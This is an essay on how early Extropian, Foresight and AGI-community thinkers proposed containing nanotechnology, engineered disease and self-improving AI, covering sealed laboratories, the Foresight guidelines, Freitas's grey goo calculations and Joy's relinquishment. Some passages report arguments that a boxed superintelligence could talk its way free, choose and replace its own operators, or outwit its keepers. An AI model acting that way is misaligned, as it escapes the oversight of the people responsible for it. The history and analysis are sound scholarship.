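# Early AGI-community proposals to contain dangerous technologies and the Singularity

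## The people, the mailing lists and the dangers they discussed

From the mid-1980s to the early 2010s, a loose community of nanotechnology enthusiasts, transhumanists and AI researchers argued about how humanity could survive technologies that did not yet exist. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing and death. Most of the community therefore looked forward to the same machines that it feared. Its members argued mainly about what had to come first, and whether anyone could hold back the most dangerous inventions in the meantime. They did so in self-published essays, at small conferences and, above all, on e-mail lists.

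### Who took part, and where

The engineer Eric Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute in 1986, the year he published *Engines of Creation*. Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology, which means building products atom by atom with molecule-sized machines, and Foresight became the meeting place for people who expected it to work. Throughout the 1990s, its members discussed how to regulate self-replicating systems, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle. Participants in a workshop that Foresight co-sponsored developed the ideas further.

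The Extropians had wider interests and stronger politics. In *The Extropian Creed*, Goertzel (2000) traced the movement to Max More, a philosophy student who co-edited the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and printed 50 copies. An e-mail list followed in 1991, a conference in 1994 and a website in 1996. The Extropians' interests ranged from life extension and machine intelligence to private money. Most were radical libertarians who wanted little or no government, whereas several ways of containing a technology need a state or something stronger. The e-mail list drew people who later became well known elsewhere. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a 2026 post about a searchable copy of the archive, quotes a list of members that includes Drexler, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

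Yudkowsky, then a young self-taught writer on AI, found the Extropians too fond of talk. Yudkowsky's announcement *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999) opened a separate list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". The Singularity is the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence drives change too fast for humans to foresee or follow. The charter ruled out discussion of philosophy, ethics and whether such a future was desirable, which belonged on the Extropians list. Discussions among the Singularitarians led to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which started in July 2000. By then Yudkowsky's circle had another list, SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", which covered superintelligent AI and threats to human survival. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first message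 to 6 February 2000. The groups overlapped so much that SL4 held live chats on the Extropians' server, and Yudkowsky thanked them for it in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*.

Ben Goertzel built AI systems. His company Intelligenesis developed one called Webmind, and he later worked on another, Novamente. He also ran the AGI list, where people discussed how to build such systems. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can learn and reason across most of the tasks humans can do. Goertzel recounted in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he had planned to call a book "Real AI" and asked friends for a less provocative title. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence", and the term caught on. Neither knew that Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, had already used it in *Nanotechnology and International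 Security*, a 1997 paper for a Foresight conference.

### Assemblers, germs and self-improving programs

An assembler is a proposed molecular machine that builds other structures, possibly including copies of itself. Early accounts describe something a few hundred atoms across, with a minute computer and an arm for placing atoms. Engineers would need to make only one, since it could make the rest. This ability to self-replicate also makes assemblers dangerous. In an example from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, a replicator copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there are more than 68 billion. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" able to live in the open could spread like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust within days. Grey goo is the usual name for this outcome, in which runaway self-replicating nanomachines consume the living world.

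Engineered disease was easier to imagine, because natural plagues already exist. People feared that genetic engineering would let somebody design an organism worse than any that evolution has produced. Gubrud considered a commonly feared example, a germ that spreads freely and kills people with particular DNA, and judged it possible but dangerous to its makers and "probably easy to defend against". Goertzel was more worried. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), he described both the assembler and an advanced genetic engineering laboratory as too dangerous to leave in the hands of unreliable human beings.

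The danger they discussed with AI was a program that rewrites itself. Yudkowsky used the term "seed AI" for a program that starts with moderate intelligence and is designed to modify its own code repeatedly until it surpasses humans. The community called the climb from roughly human to far superhuman intelligence a "hard takeoff" if it took only hours, days or weeks. According to Goertzel, Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff was the most likely course and expected it to be at the fast end of that range. A hard takeoff would leave no time to notice and correct a mistake in the program's goals.

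Participants treated these problems as connected. Goertzel pointed out that molecular nanotechnology would supply extremely powerful hardware for AI, and that a detailed biological understanding of the brain would let people copy human intelligence in software and then improve on it. AGI in turn would speed up everything else. A scheme that contained only one of the technologies might therefore fail because of another.

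### Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's Singularity

The reasoning behind seed AI was already more than thirty years old. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided, Good added, that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

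The first round of improvement follows almost automatically from the definition, because a machine that outperforms everyone at everything must be better at designing machines than the people who design them. Later rounds also depend on the assumption that improvements do not become so much harder that the process stalls. Good does not defend that assumption in the passage or estimate how fast the explosion would be.

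Good opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he did not offer the argument as a reason to stop. But he also thought about control. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, quotes Good in 1970 on why people could not rely on being able to switch the machine off (writing as lukeprog, 2012, in *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The machine could recommend its own operators, choose older men who did not fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Good concluded that people should watch the machine's motivation, and he called for an association to study the problem, which the Singularity Institute took up thirty years later.

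Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, gave the idea the name that the community adopted. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, spoke to a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, and his case goes roughly like this:

1. Technology will soon produce greater-than-human intelligence. It could come from AI, from large computer networks that "wake up", from close links between people and computers, or from biology. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.
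2. Once such intelligence drives progress, progress goes much faster, and it includes the creation of still greater intelligence on a still shorter time scale.
3. The nearest precedent is the arrival of human thought. Natural selection tests ideas by letting animals live or die, while people can run the test in their heads, thousands of times faster. Minds above ours would widen the gap again.
4. Human models of the future therefore stop working at that point, and so, most probably, does human control.

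Vinge went further than Good by arguing that nobody could prevent this. Every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a law against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Locking the machine up would not help either, because a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to find advice that sounds helpful but would also set it free. Built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the rivals.

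These arguments rest on incentives and analogy, and Vinge qualified them in two ways. He wrote that the Singularity might never happen if the brain's computing power turned out to be vastly greater than most people assumed. He also wrote that even if it was certain to come, "we are the initiators", and people could still set the initial conditions. Much of the later debate falls under this second qualification. A person who accepted Vinge's case against prohibition could still try to influence which machine came first, or in what order the technologies arrived.

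### One person with the means to kill everyone

The matter seemed urgent on the premise that ordinary people would be able to use these technologies. Goertzel argued in 2004 that once technology develops far enough, destroying all life on Earth may become so easy for "a moderately intelligent human" that somebody will do it. According to a slogan called "Moore's Law of Mad Science", the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that the slogan came up as an argument for caution when four veterans of the Extropians list, including More and Yudkowsky, debated AI in January 2026.

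Goertzel explained why the obvious comparison, to nuclear weapons, was not reassuring. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to obtain and takes large plants to make, and governments can watch those plants. But an assembler would build copies of itself from common matter, a microbe grows by itself, and a program can be duplicated for free. Goertzel allowed that safeguards might hold for some of these technologies, but said that a single one that resisted them would be enough to end everything.

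The number of people able to destroy the world matters more than how wicked they are, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a million people have this ability, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of trying and succeeding. The yearly risk is one in a thousand, or a little under one in ten over a century. If a hundred million people have the ability, the yearly risk rises to about one in ten, and a century without disaster becomes almost impossible, even though no individual is more dangerous. Nobody had measured any of these quantities.

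Not all participants thought every dangerous technology would be within easy reach. In *Security and Naughty Tech*, a message to the Extropians list, O'Regan (1999) guessed that nanotechnology would stay out of reach of the everyday hacker, at least outside universities. O'Regan found software AI more frightening because it might need only an ordinary computer. O'Regan saw no hope in regulation and wondered whether "some kind of world government might help", but expected the libertarian list to object, adding in brackets the sound of indignant screams and flying fruit.

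Gubrud disagreed more seriously with the premise. He argued that a focused effort to build assemblers would cost billions of dollars, and that it would be foolish to expect a small team to manage it in the near term. The danger he saw was from states. Assemblers or automated factories would let a country multiply its arsenal quickly, and its rivals would feel pressure to strike or arm first, which could lead to a world war even without a madman. Gubrud also expected the cost to fall steeply, so countries unable to afford a crash programme would not be far behind the leaders. If costs keep falling after that, the danger from states becomes the one Goertzel described. The disagreement is then largely about how long this would take, and whether governments could use the time to build the international security system that Gubrud thought necessary.

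### A small circle and its archive

The community was tiny relative to the scale of its subject. One of the Extropy Institute's founders recalled, in a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, that it began as "two graduate students" with no money. Its magazine reached several thousand subscribers. Traffic on the e-mail list varied widely. *Extropians List Statistics 5/23* (NetSurfer, 1994) relays figures for a quiet period in which 21 people sent 24 messages, while a single folder from 2000 in the index *Extropians By Subject* holds 1,633. About 2,000 people wrote the main archive's 130,000 messages over roughly eight years. According to SL4's chat page, visitors would find "a dozen or more people" there at any hour. Goertzel told MIRI in an interview that finding enough contributors for the first AGI book took some searching.

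Few had any means of acting on their conclusions. In his 1999 charter, Yudkowsky listed as a repeated complaint about the Extropians that none of the people talking had the resources to do anything, and he offered to relax the entry standards for "any random millionaire". A former reader of the SL4 and AGI lists, writing on APIContext's company blog, remembered most of the discussion as little more than "hobbyist level", with a few people, including Goertzel, attempting something more substantial.

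Messages from such lists are good evidence that somebody made an argument by a certain date, in certain words, and of whether others answered it. But they are poor evidence of what the community believed, since readers who didn't post left no record of their views and nobody took a proper poll. Their tone can also make them hard to interpret. O'Regan's message, for example, contains both a serious argument about cheap technology and a scene in which a lone rebel fights back with a self-replicating copy of Windows 98.

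The archive is also incomplete. Muehlhauser wrote that subscribers had agreed to keep everything before 1998 private. The programmer Wei Dai replied that the public files included 1996 and 1997, and Muehlhauser conceded that he had probably got the year wrong. Either way, most of the list's first five years are missing. Some dates are wrong, since the index of the folder with 1,633 messages gives a range of 1996 to 2036. Posts to the Singularitarian list were semi-confidential by default, and Yudkowsky signed his announcement of the list with a warning that he was not telling readers everything he thought he knew. People also changed their minds. In 1999 Yudkowsky wanted the Singularity as fast as possible, but he now says that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI.

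### The five proposals

Drexler wanted researchers to develop replicators inside sealed laboratories and to have working defensive nanotechnology before an attacker had offensive nanotechnology. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called for relinquishment, which meant giving up research into technologies judged too dangerous. Some participants considered policing AI research by law or stopping it by force. Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute hoped to build a Friendly AI, one designed so that its goals would be benevolent to humanity and stay that way, before anyone released a worse AI or a working assembler. Goertzel suggested a limited guardian, an AI somewhat smarter than humans that would block dangerous technologies and delay the Singularity until people understood it better.

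## Sealed laboratories and defensive nanotechnology

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler expected somebody to build assemblers whatever everyone else decided. He cared about who would build them first and what that group would do next. He called this group the "leading force" and hoped it would be the democracies, acting together. He wanted it to lock its replicators away, share their products widely, and use the time gained to build defences against anybody else's replicators.

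He thought the locks were necessary because attack would be possible before defence. A dangerous replicator is far simpler to design than a system that can stop it, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. The defences would also contain assembler-built parts, so nobody could finish them until assemblers existed. Even a careful leader would therefore have to live through a "time of danger", when replicators were possible but the defences were not ready.

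### Why Drexler expected a ban to fail

Drexler considered stopping the research. He argued that if individual researchers refused the work, others would carry on, and if a country or an alliance outlawed it, a more repressive state would take the lead. He thought giving up the research in this way would be worse than giving up nuclear weapons. A country without nuclear weapons can still resist an occupier, because nuclear bombs are useless for governing people. An occupier with assemblers and advanced AI could fill the country with tiny surveillance devices, and would not even need the inhabitants' labour.

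A worldwide treaty with inspections looked more promising to him, but he doubted that negotiators could agree where to draw the line. Biochemistry leads to nanotechnology, and computing to AI, in small steps that each bring medical, military or commercial benefits. Inspectors would also struggle to find violations, since replicators are microscopic and software is intangible. Enforcing a ban by war would mean conquering and occupying nuclear-armed countries. The conqueror would then have to restrain its own scientists and monitor the whole world forever, and there would be no defences against any replicator that slipped through.

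He was almost as doubtful about racing ahead in secret, since the Soviet Union would find out and might attack while it still could. He also distrusted a balance of power, because with fast replicators a lag of a single day could be fatal. He thought protest could be useful for delaying particular threats until the defences were ready.

### How a sealed laboratory would work

The simplest precaution is to build replicators that cannot live in the wild. A replicator can carry a counter that stops it after a fixed number of copies, or it can depend on an artificial "vitamin" that exists only in the laboratory. To keep it from evolving past these limits, engineers can give it several copies of its instructions, which it compares to correct errors. Drexler added that most computer programs fail when changed at random, so a replicator run by a computer would be unlikely to evolve anyway.

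Theft worried him more than stray replicators, because a thief is intelligent. To leave people little reason to steal, he proposed that the leading force hand out "limited assemblers", which would make houses, computers or toothbrushes on request but could not make weapons or unrestricted copies of themselves. Scientists and engineers would still need assemblers that they could program freely, so he designed the sealed assembler laboratory for them.

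The sealed laboratory is about the size of a thumb and plugs into a computer. The user moves a simulated assembler arm on the screen with a joystick, and a real arm makes the same movements in a chamber no wider than a human hair, which has room for millions of assemblers. Almost everything else in the device is there to destroy them. Under an outer layer of sensors lies a thick shell of diamond composite, then insulation, then a peppercorn-sized shell of metal and oxidiser containing igniters. A smaller shell and more sensors surround the chamber itself. If anything breaks through the sensors from either side, the igniters fire. The metal and oxidiser burn in a fraction of a second, at nearly the temperature of the Sun's surface, and melt whatever is in the chamber, while the diamond shell holds in the pressure.

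Drexler trusted the seal because its layers of sensors were redundant. If each layer missed one intrusion in a hundred and the layers failed independently, five layers would all miss the same intrusion only once in ten billion tries. Drexler acknowledged that this calculation fails if the layers share a design flaw, so he recommended using components that different teams had designed separately.

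Only information is supposed to leave the laboratory. Inventors would submit useful designs to public review, and limited assemblers would then make them for everyone. But Drexler expected people to build and test "even voracious replicators" in these devices, and an inventor could take out the tested design of a destructive replicator while the machine itself stayed sealed inside. The inventor would then lack only an unrestricted assembler to build it. To make that harder to get, Drexler suggested, as a delaying tactic, that the leading force destroy its records of how it had built the first assemblers.

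### Active shields

Drexler thought that some independent group would eventually rebuild the technology, and that only policing on a totalitarian scale could prevent it. The world would then need active shields, automated defences that find and destroy dangerous replicators much as white blood cells destroy germs. Engineers, hobbyists and automated design systems would develop these shields by competing inside sealed laboratories, some building attackers and others defenders. The most promising shields would then be tested in Earthlike environments in space.

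Drexler could not describe a shield in detail, so he argued that one must be possible. He took the fact that cells have fought off viruses for a billion years as proof that molecular machines can defeat molecular replicators. He added that defenders fight on home ground, with prepared stockpiles and positions. The leading force would also have a temporary but overwhelming military advantage and would probably use it to keep rivals from catching up, so a shield would face only what an attacker could gather in secret. If automated engineering ran a million times faster than human engineers, a one-year lead would be equal to a million years of human design work.

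The biological precedent is weaker than it looks. Drexler conceded that immune defences often fail, but a species can survive such failures because some of its members live. There is only one biosphere, so a planetary shield must never fail completely. The argument from the leader's advantage is better, but it makes the shield depend on one power first disarming, or at least outpacing, everyone else. Drexler accepted that this would concentrate more power than anyone had ever held, and he looked to constitutional checks and public scrutiny to restrain it. He also advised the leading force not to threaten any government's control of its own territory, but it is hard to see how it could follow that advice if a hostile government began building replicators at home.

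### Freitas's calculation of how fast grey goo could spread

Drexler had not calculated what would limit the spread of grey goo. Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, attempted the calculation soon after Joy's essay appeared. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) estimated that the smallest machine able to live off plants and animals would contain about 70 million atoms and need about 100 seconds to copy itself. If nothing slowed them down, the descendants of one such machine would consume the biosphere in a little over two hours. The wind would take about a month to carry them round the globe from one site, but an attacker who released them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites could cut that to six hours.

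Waste heat is a much tighter limit. Turning living matter into diamond-like machinery would release about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of product, roughly five times what a kilogram of wood gives off when it burns. The Earth gets rid of extra heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only when it is hotter. Freitas therefore calculated the shortest time in which the replicators could complete their last doubling without pushing the surface above a given temperature:

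t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S)

Here E is the heat that the last doubling releases, R is the Earth's radius, T is the surface temperature, and S is the heat arriving from the Sun. The constants ε and σ describe how well a warm surface radiates. The table gives rounded results for two values of the waste heat.

| Warming of the Earth's surface | Last doubling at 100 MJ per kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ per kg |
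|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | 20 months | 14 hours |
| 19 °C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 39 °C | 6 to 7 weeks | 1 hour |
| 92 °C (water boils) | 12 days | 17 minutes |

The designer of a replicator therefore has to choose between speed and stealth. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, replicators that warm the planet by 4 °C, which Freitas took as roughly the threshold for immediate detection, need about 20 months. Faster ones produce more heat, which makes them easier to detect and, beyond a certain point, destroys the biomass they feed on. Replicators that keep the warming to 19 °C must stop growing exponentially when they make up only 0.001 per cent of living matter, and their last 17 doublings take about seven months. Very slow replicators could escape heat sensors, but they would take many years and might have to consume 0.4 to 10 per cent of the world's biomass each year just to outpace regrowth.

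The table's right-hand column is much less reassuring. Drexler had calculated that nearly reversible chemistry might in theory release only a thousandth as much heat. Freitas replied that nobody knew how to design such a machine, and that after billions of years of evolution photosynthesis still uses about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon it fixes. His margin of months therefore applies to early, inefficient nanotechnology, and better engineering would shrink it.

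Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring would catch every scenario he examined in time, but his own figures make this look doubtful for one of them, "grey dust". The dust would float in the air, feed on carbon dioxide and run on sunlight, until it blotted out the sun. Existing instruments would detect it when it blocked one per cent of the light, about three and a half hours before complete darkness. Freitas suggested that better dust monitors might detect it at a millionth of that level, but the dust would multiply so fast that this would add only about ten and a half hours of warning. He proposed launching 88 kilograms of defensive robots from each of a million sites, about one per town, to drag a fine net through the whole atmosphere. One sweep would take a day, so the robots would have to be in place everywhere before anyone released the dust.

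He therefore recommended that satellites continuously watch the Earth's surface for unexplained hot spots, and called for a long research programme on defences, possibly followed by direct sampling of land, sea and air for stray machines. He also asked for an immediate international moratorium on building replicators that forage for themselves, though not on simulating them in software. In a May 2000 message to the Extropians list, *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Hal Finney welcomed the paper for bringing hard numbers to a debate "too often about generalities", although he had "a number of concerns" about it.

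### The Foresight guidelines

While Freitas was calculating what escaped replicators could do, Drexler's colleagues were writing rules to keep them from escaping. The rules grew out of a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, and Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) announced the first public version that June. The central rule is that artificial replicators must not be capable of replicating in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Most of the others are ways to guarantee this, and several come straight from *Engines of Creation*:

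- A device should depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not occur in nature.
- It should need a signal from outside before it can replicate. Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture" works like this, since the machines receive their instructions from a central source and cannot copy themselves without it.
- It should have a termination date, and replicating systems should leave an audit trail.
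- It should encrypt its own blueprint, so that a single copying error turns the whole plan into nonsense and mutants cannot survive.

The rules were voluntary, modelled on the US National Institutes of Health guidelines on genetic engineering, which privately funded laboratories had followed without being required to. The Foresight Institute group did not endorse a treaty, and it worried mainly that a ban would be incomplete. It argued that if a ban was 99.99 per cent effective, the remaining 0.01 per cent would develop the technology alone. The group preferred incentives, such as cheaper insurance for companies that complied. Joy, by then the best-known advocate of giving up the research, joined a discussion of the draft in May 2000 and suggested that developers should have to carry insurance.

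Most support for the rules came from people connected to their drafters. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* records that the first corporate supporter was Zyvex, which employed Freitas and Merkle, who had both helped to write the rules. The physicist Freeman Dyson found the rules "a bit too cautious". In 2003 they influenced the wording of a bill in the US House of Representatives, which called for a study of self-replicating machines, encryption and defensive technologies. The final law required only a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

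### Manufacturing without free-living replicators

A year later Drexler withdrew one of the assumptions that had made the rules seem necessary. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that a nanotechnology industry would not need free-living replicators. Early proposals had assumed that, because one assembler makes very little, it must first make trillions of copies of itself. Phoenix and Drexler instead proposed a nanofactory, a larger machine in which many tiny fabricators sit in fixed positions and pass parts along. Such factories could still multiply production quickly, but they would not need to move about, live off natural materials or mutate, and none of their parts would have to survive alone.

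The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes at length, explained that a nanofactory's fabricator is very different from grey goo. A free-living replicator must combine five abilities in one tiny package: travelling, protecting itself with a shell, carrying and reading its own blueprints, digesting whatever it finds, and building. The fabricator can only build, and it stops when unplugged. The Center concluded that molecular manufacturing carried no risk of producing grey goo by accident.

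This argument is strong because an engineer would have to add the missing abilities on purpose and would gain nothing useful from them. It also weakens Drexler's 1986 doubt that anyone could find a natural line at which to stop nanotechnology. He and Phoenix later wrote, however, that governments could and should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating machine. Inspectors would know what to look for, though they would still have trouble finding it.

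By then Drexler regretted how famous the danger had become. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that talk of runaway machines had hampered rational debate and distracted from issues such as strategic competition. The Foresight Institute revised its guidelines that year to accept that manufacturing did not need self-replication, but kept its rules for assemblers as a precaution. Other scientists doubted that either kind of machine could work. Open Philanthropy lists the chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, the physicist Richard Jones and the Royal Society among the critics, and reports Drexler's reply that they had misunderstood his work. Nobody has yet built an assembler, so all the figures for attack and defence are still calculations.

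### Why safe designs do not stop an attacker

Counters, vitamins and nanofactories protect people from their own mistakes, but they depend on the designer's cooperation. An attacker can leave them out or, more easily, remove them from a safe design. The futurist Ray Kurzweil (2006), who sat on Zyvex's board, observed in *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* that an attacker could defeat the broadcast architecture by altering a machine to keep its instructions and pass them on to its copies. Designers could respond by giving the machine too little memory to hold the full instructions, but the attacker could add memory. Encryption might last no longer than the copy protection on music files. He noted that the voluntary rules geneticists adopted at the Asilomar conference in 1975 had worked well for more than a quarter of a century, but that a bioterrorist has no reason to follow them.

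An attacker also need not be as clever as the designer. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* compares the situation to computer viruses, whose most skilled authors often publish their code without spreading the viruses themselves. Less skilled people, known as "script kiddies", then download the code and release it. One Austrian programmer had put a tool online that asked a few questions and produced a working malicious program. If the same division of labour appeared in nanotechnology, a single published design would be enough to equip attackers who could never have produced it themselves.

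A deliberate release could also be planned to do more damage than an accidental one. Kurzweil imagined replicators that spread around the world for several weeks while using only one carbon atom in every thousand trillion, too few for anyone to notice. On a signal, they would multiply in place and destroy the biosphere in 50 doublings, or about 90 minutes. That figure ignores Freitas's heat limit. With any known chemistry, the vegetation would catch fire long before the replicators had finished converting it, though the fire would still serve an attacker who wanted to destroy life.

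Freitas had already recognised this weakness in his own reassurance. He described an attack in which replicators multiply quietly, then stop copying themselves and start killing. While they multiply, the defenders have the advantage, because wrecking a complex machine takes less effort than building one. If a defender needs ten seconds to find and disable a replicator that takes 100 seconds to copy itself, defenders with a tenth of the attackers' total mass can keep the population from growing. Once the killing starts, the defenders can count only on what they prepared earlier, so they must find the replicators early. Freitas calculated that checking every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year would take a thousand billion billion microscopic robots inside the world's plants and animals. Together, the robots would fill only about 1,000 cubic metres.

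### An immune system for the planet

Some people feared the active shield as much as grey goo. Joy, in Wired (2000), called some of Drexler's safeguards naive and said of the shield that "nothing could prevent it from developing autoimmune problems" and attacking the biosphere. When Freitas offered a more detailed version, Joy replied that it was too "outlandishly dangerous" to deploy. He also quoted the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who suspected that research on a perfect missile defence would produce, as a by-product, weapons far worse than missiles.

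Clarke's remark points to a danger besides malfunction. Machines that can enter every cell on Earth and destroy whatever is on their list would give great power to whoever writes the list. Drexler had considered this problem for missile defence, and suggested a system that would fire only at mass launches, could not tell one side from the other and took no daily orders from any general. That works for missiles, because a mass launch always looks much the same. But attackers would keep inventing new replicators, so somebody would have to keep updating the shield's list, and that person could also add a crop or an ethnic group.

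Kurzweil answered the autoimmune objection by pointing out that human immune systems sometimes attack the body, yet nobody would choose to live without one, because they would die within weeks. He expected a planetary immune system to develop piece by piece, as antivirus software had. The comparison with the body is fair only if the threat already exists. People need immune systems because they cannot abolish bacteria, whereas Joy hoped that nobody would ever build the replicators. Joy's objection is decisive if research can be stopped, since the shield would then add a danger and remove none, but if research can't be stopped, Kurzweil's reply is hard to resist. Antivirus software is also a poor guide to how safe a shield would keep people, because its makers usually learn about a new virus from its first victims. Kurzweil replied that society would respond far more seriously to lethal replicators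 than to a nuisance like a computer virus. That is likely, but the response would still have to come before the first attack.

Kurzweil and Freitas disagreed about whether the shield's defenders would need to copy themselves, which affects how dangerous the shield would be. Freitas thought that factories stationed around the world could produce enough defenders that did not replicate. Kurzweil accepted this for the early years, but expected that once advanced AI was designing the attackers, defenders would have to multiply on the spot. He therefore wanted an exception to the Foresight rule against replicators in the wild. A faulty shield of Freitas's kind could do great harm, but the number of machines its factories had made would limit the damage, whereas Kurzweil's would have no such limit and could become the grey goo it was meant to prevent.

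Joy moved partway towards his opponents. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes him in late 2003 as saying that, since the technologies would not stop on their own, people should "give the good guys a head start". Kurzweil admitted that the approach would not work against a hostile AI, because a greater intelligence would always find a way round a lesser one's measures. Drexler had been more hopeful in 1986, arguing that AI systems should be able to control other AI systems, just as institutions keep other institutions in check. The Singularity Institute later proposed a more drastic version, in which a single benevolent AI would come first and provide the defence.

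## Giving up dangerous research

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000) proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge" in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. By robotics he mainly meant machines as intelligent as people. He wanted researchers to stop before defenses were needed, because defensive machines seemed to him at least as dangerous as the replicators they would fight. He also considered escape into space, but most people would have to stay behind, and the danger might follow those who left.

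Joy had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and was chief scientist at Sun Microsystems. He began to worry in 1998, when Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book about people merging with robots. One passage warned that people might hand over decision after decision to machines, until turning them off "would amount to suicide". Joy saw some merit in the reasoning, although the passage turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. The following summer a physicist told Joy that circuits made of single molecules had become practical. Joy had come to doubt that nanotechnology would work soon, but he now thought assemblers likely within 20 years. He also expected the computers of 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which might be enough for an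 intelligent robot.

### Why knowledge would be enough

Joy's case depends on self-replication reducing what an attacker needs. He argued, as Goertzel later did, that an attacker needs many nuclear bombs but only one working replicator, and that if the raw materials are common, only the design is scarce. Joy called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

Designs are hard to guard, and Joy expected them to come from companies, which had little reason to try. Companies were developing the new technologies for sale, in small steps that each looked sensible, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories and kept the results secret for as long as they could. Joy also thought an attacker would not have to be suicidal, because a nanotechnological weapon could be built to attack only one region or only people with particular genes.

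On this reasoning, the best time to ban a design is before it exists, because the ban then has to restrain only the people able to invent it, rather than everyone able to copy it. Joy feared that the time to act would be short and that nobody would notice it running out. The last step in proving the atomic bomb had been large and hard, but self-replication might arrive as suddenly as the first cloned mammal.

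### Lessons from nuclear and biological weapons

Joy drew his warning from the physicists who built the atomic bomb. They began because Hitler might get one first, but continued after Germany surrendered. Robert Oppenheimer, who led them, argued for continuing so that the soon-to-be-founded United Nations would know in advance that such weapons existed. Joy suspected that the real reason was momentum, because the first test was close. After the war, Oppenheimer helped write a plan for countries to hand their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. A version went to the United Nations in 1946, but governments never adopted it, and the Soviet Union exploded its own bomb in 1949. Joy concluded that scientists must take responsibility early, because projects gain momentum and arms races are very hard to end.

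Joy drew hope from the United States' decision to give up developing biological weapons. It did so without waiting for anyone else, and an international treaty followed in 1972. In Joy's account, the Americans realised that such weapons would take an enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so the country would be safer if it never created them. Joy made the same kind of argument about replicators, and biological weapons gave him an example of a great power acting on it.

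The precedent only partly supports Joy's proposal, because the treaty banned weapons but not microbiology, and Joy wanted to limit the underlying knowledge. The Foresight Institute made a similar distinction in its guidelines, which described nanotechnology as a way of making things, closer to chemistry than to chemical weapons. It thought treaties might cover particular uses of nanotechnology but should not cover the technology itself.

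### Inspections and an oath for scientists

Joy admitted that inspection becomes harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work. Nuclear technology had been easier to inspect because its military and commercial uses were reasonably separate and instruments could measure the radioactivity from tests. The new technologies had no such division. He therefore wanted verification like that for biological weapons, "but on an unprecedented scale", covering computer networks as well as laboratories. The biological weapons treaty was a poor model, however, because it provided for no routine inspections. Companies would have to open their secrets to inspectors, so Joy suggested new legal protection for intellectual property. He also expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

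Joy's proposal required scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction, and blow the whistle on violations "even at high personal cost". He said he would be obliged to stop working on more reliable software if he came to believe that it made the world more dangerous. Such an oath could be effective while only a few specialists can do the work, but once thousands of people can, one person who ignores it may be enough to make it fail.

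Joy never listed the experiments he would forbid, so inspectors would not know what to look for and scientists would not know what to refuse. He was also less hopeful in conversation than in print. On the day the magazine went on sale, Markoff (2000) reported that Joy doubted anyone could restrain commercial development.

### Kurzweil's shorter list

Joy settled on relinquishment after ruling out every other option. A critic could answer him by showing that the danger was smaller than he thought, or that another course was safer. Joy had already acknowledged that relinquishment would be difficult, so pointing out the difficulty was not enough to answer him.

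Kurzweil (2000) accepted the danger, and wrote in *Promise and Peril* that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. But he disagreed with Joy about how much to give up. Kaczynski wanted to give up all modern technology, and Joy's proposal seemed to cover whole fields. Kurzweil favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, which would give up only specific capabilities. He named replication in a natural environment and replication from instructions stored in the machine itself, both familiar from the Foresight guidelines. Merkle's broadcast architecture was meant to avoid the second.

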